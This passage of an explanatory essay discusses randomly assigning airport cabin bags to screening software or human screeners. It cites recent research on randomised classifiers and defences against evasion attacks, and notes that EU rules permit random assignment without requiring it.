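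An airport could follow this method for software, since several programs can examine the same image in a few seconds. It can't copy screeners, dogs or slower scanners that way, and it doesn't have enough of them to check everything, so random assignment is most useful for them.

Recent research hasn't settled how much software itself gains from randomness. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) identifies sufficient conditions for the best random classifier to beat the best fixed one, and finds that training the random one takes a comparable amount of data. In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) conclude that randomness can be crucial when a program must choose among more than two labels. That matters less for baggage, where the main decision is whether to search. Work on defences of this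 kind continues, for instance in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, a workshop paper on evasion attacks by Memarzadehsaghezi, Hashemi and colleagues (2026).

*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* also warns that regulations in some fields may limit random decisions. The EU's public rules for cabin bags would apparently let an airport with suitable equipment choose at random between a screener and approved software, but they don't require this or set a minimum share of bags for the screener.
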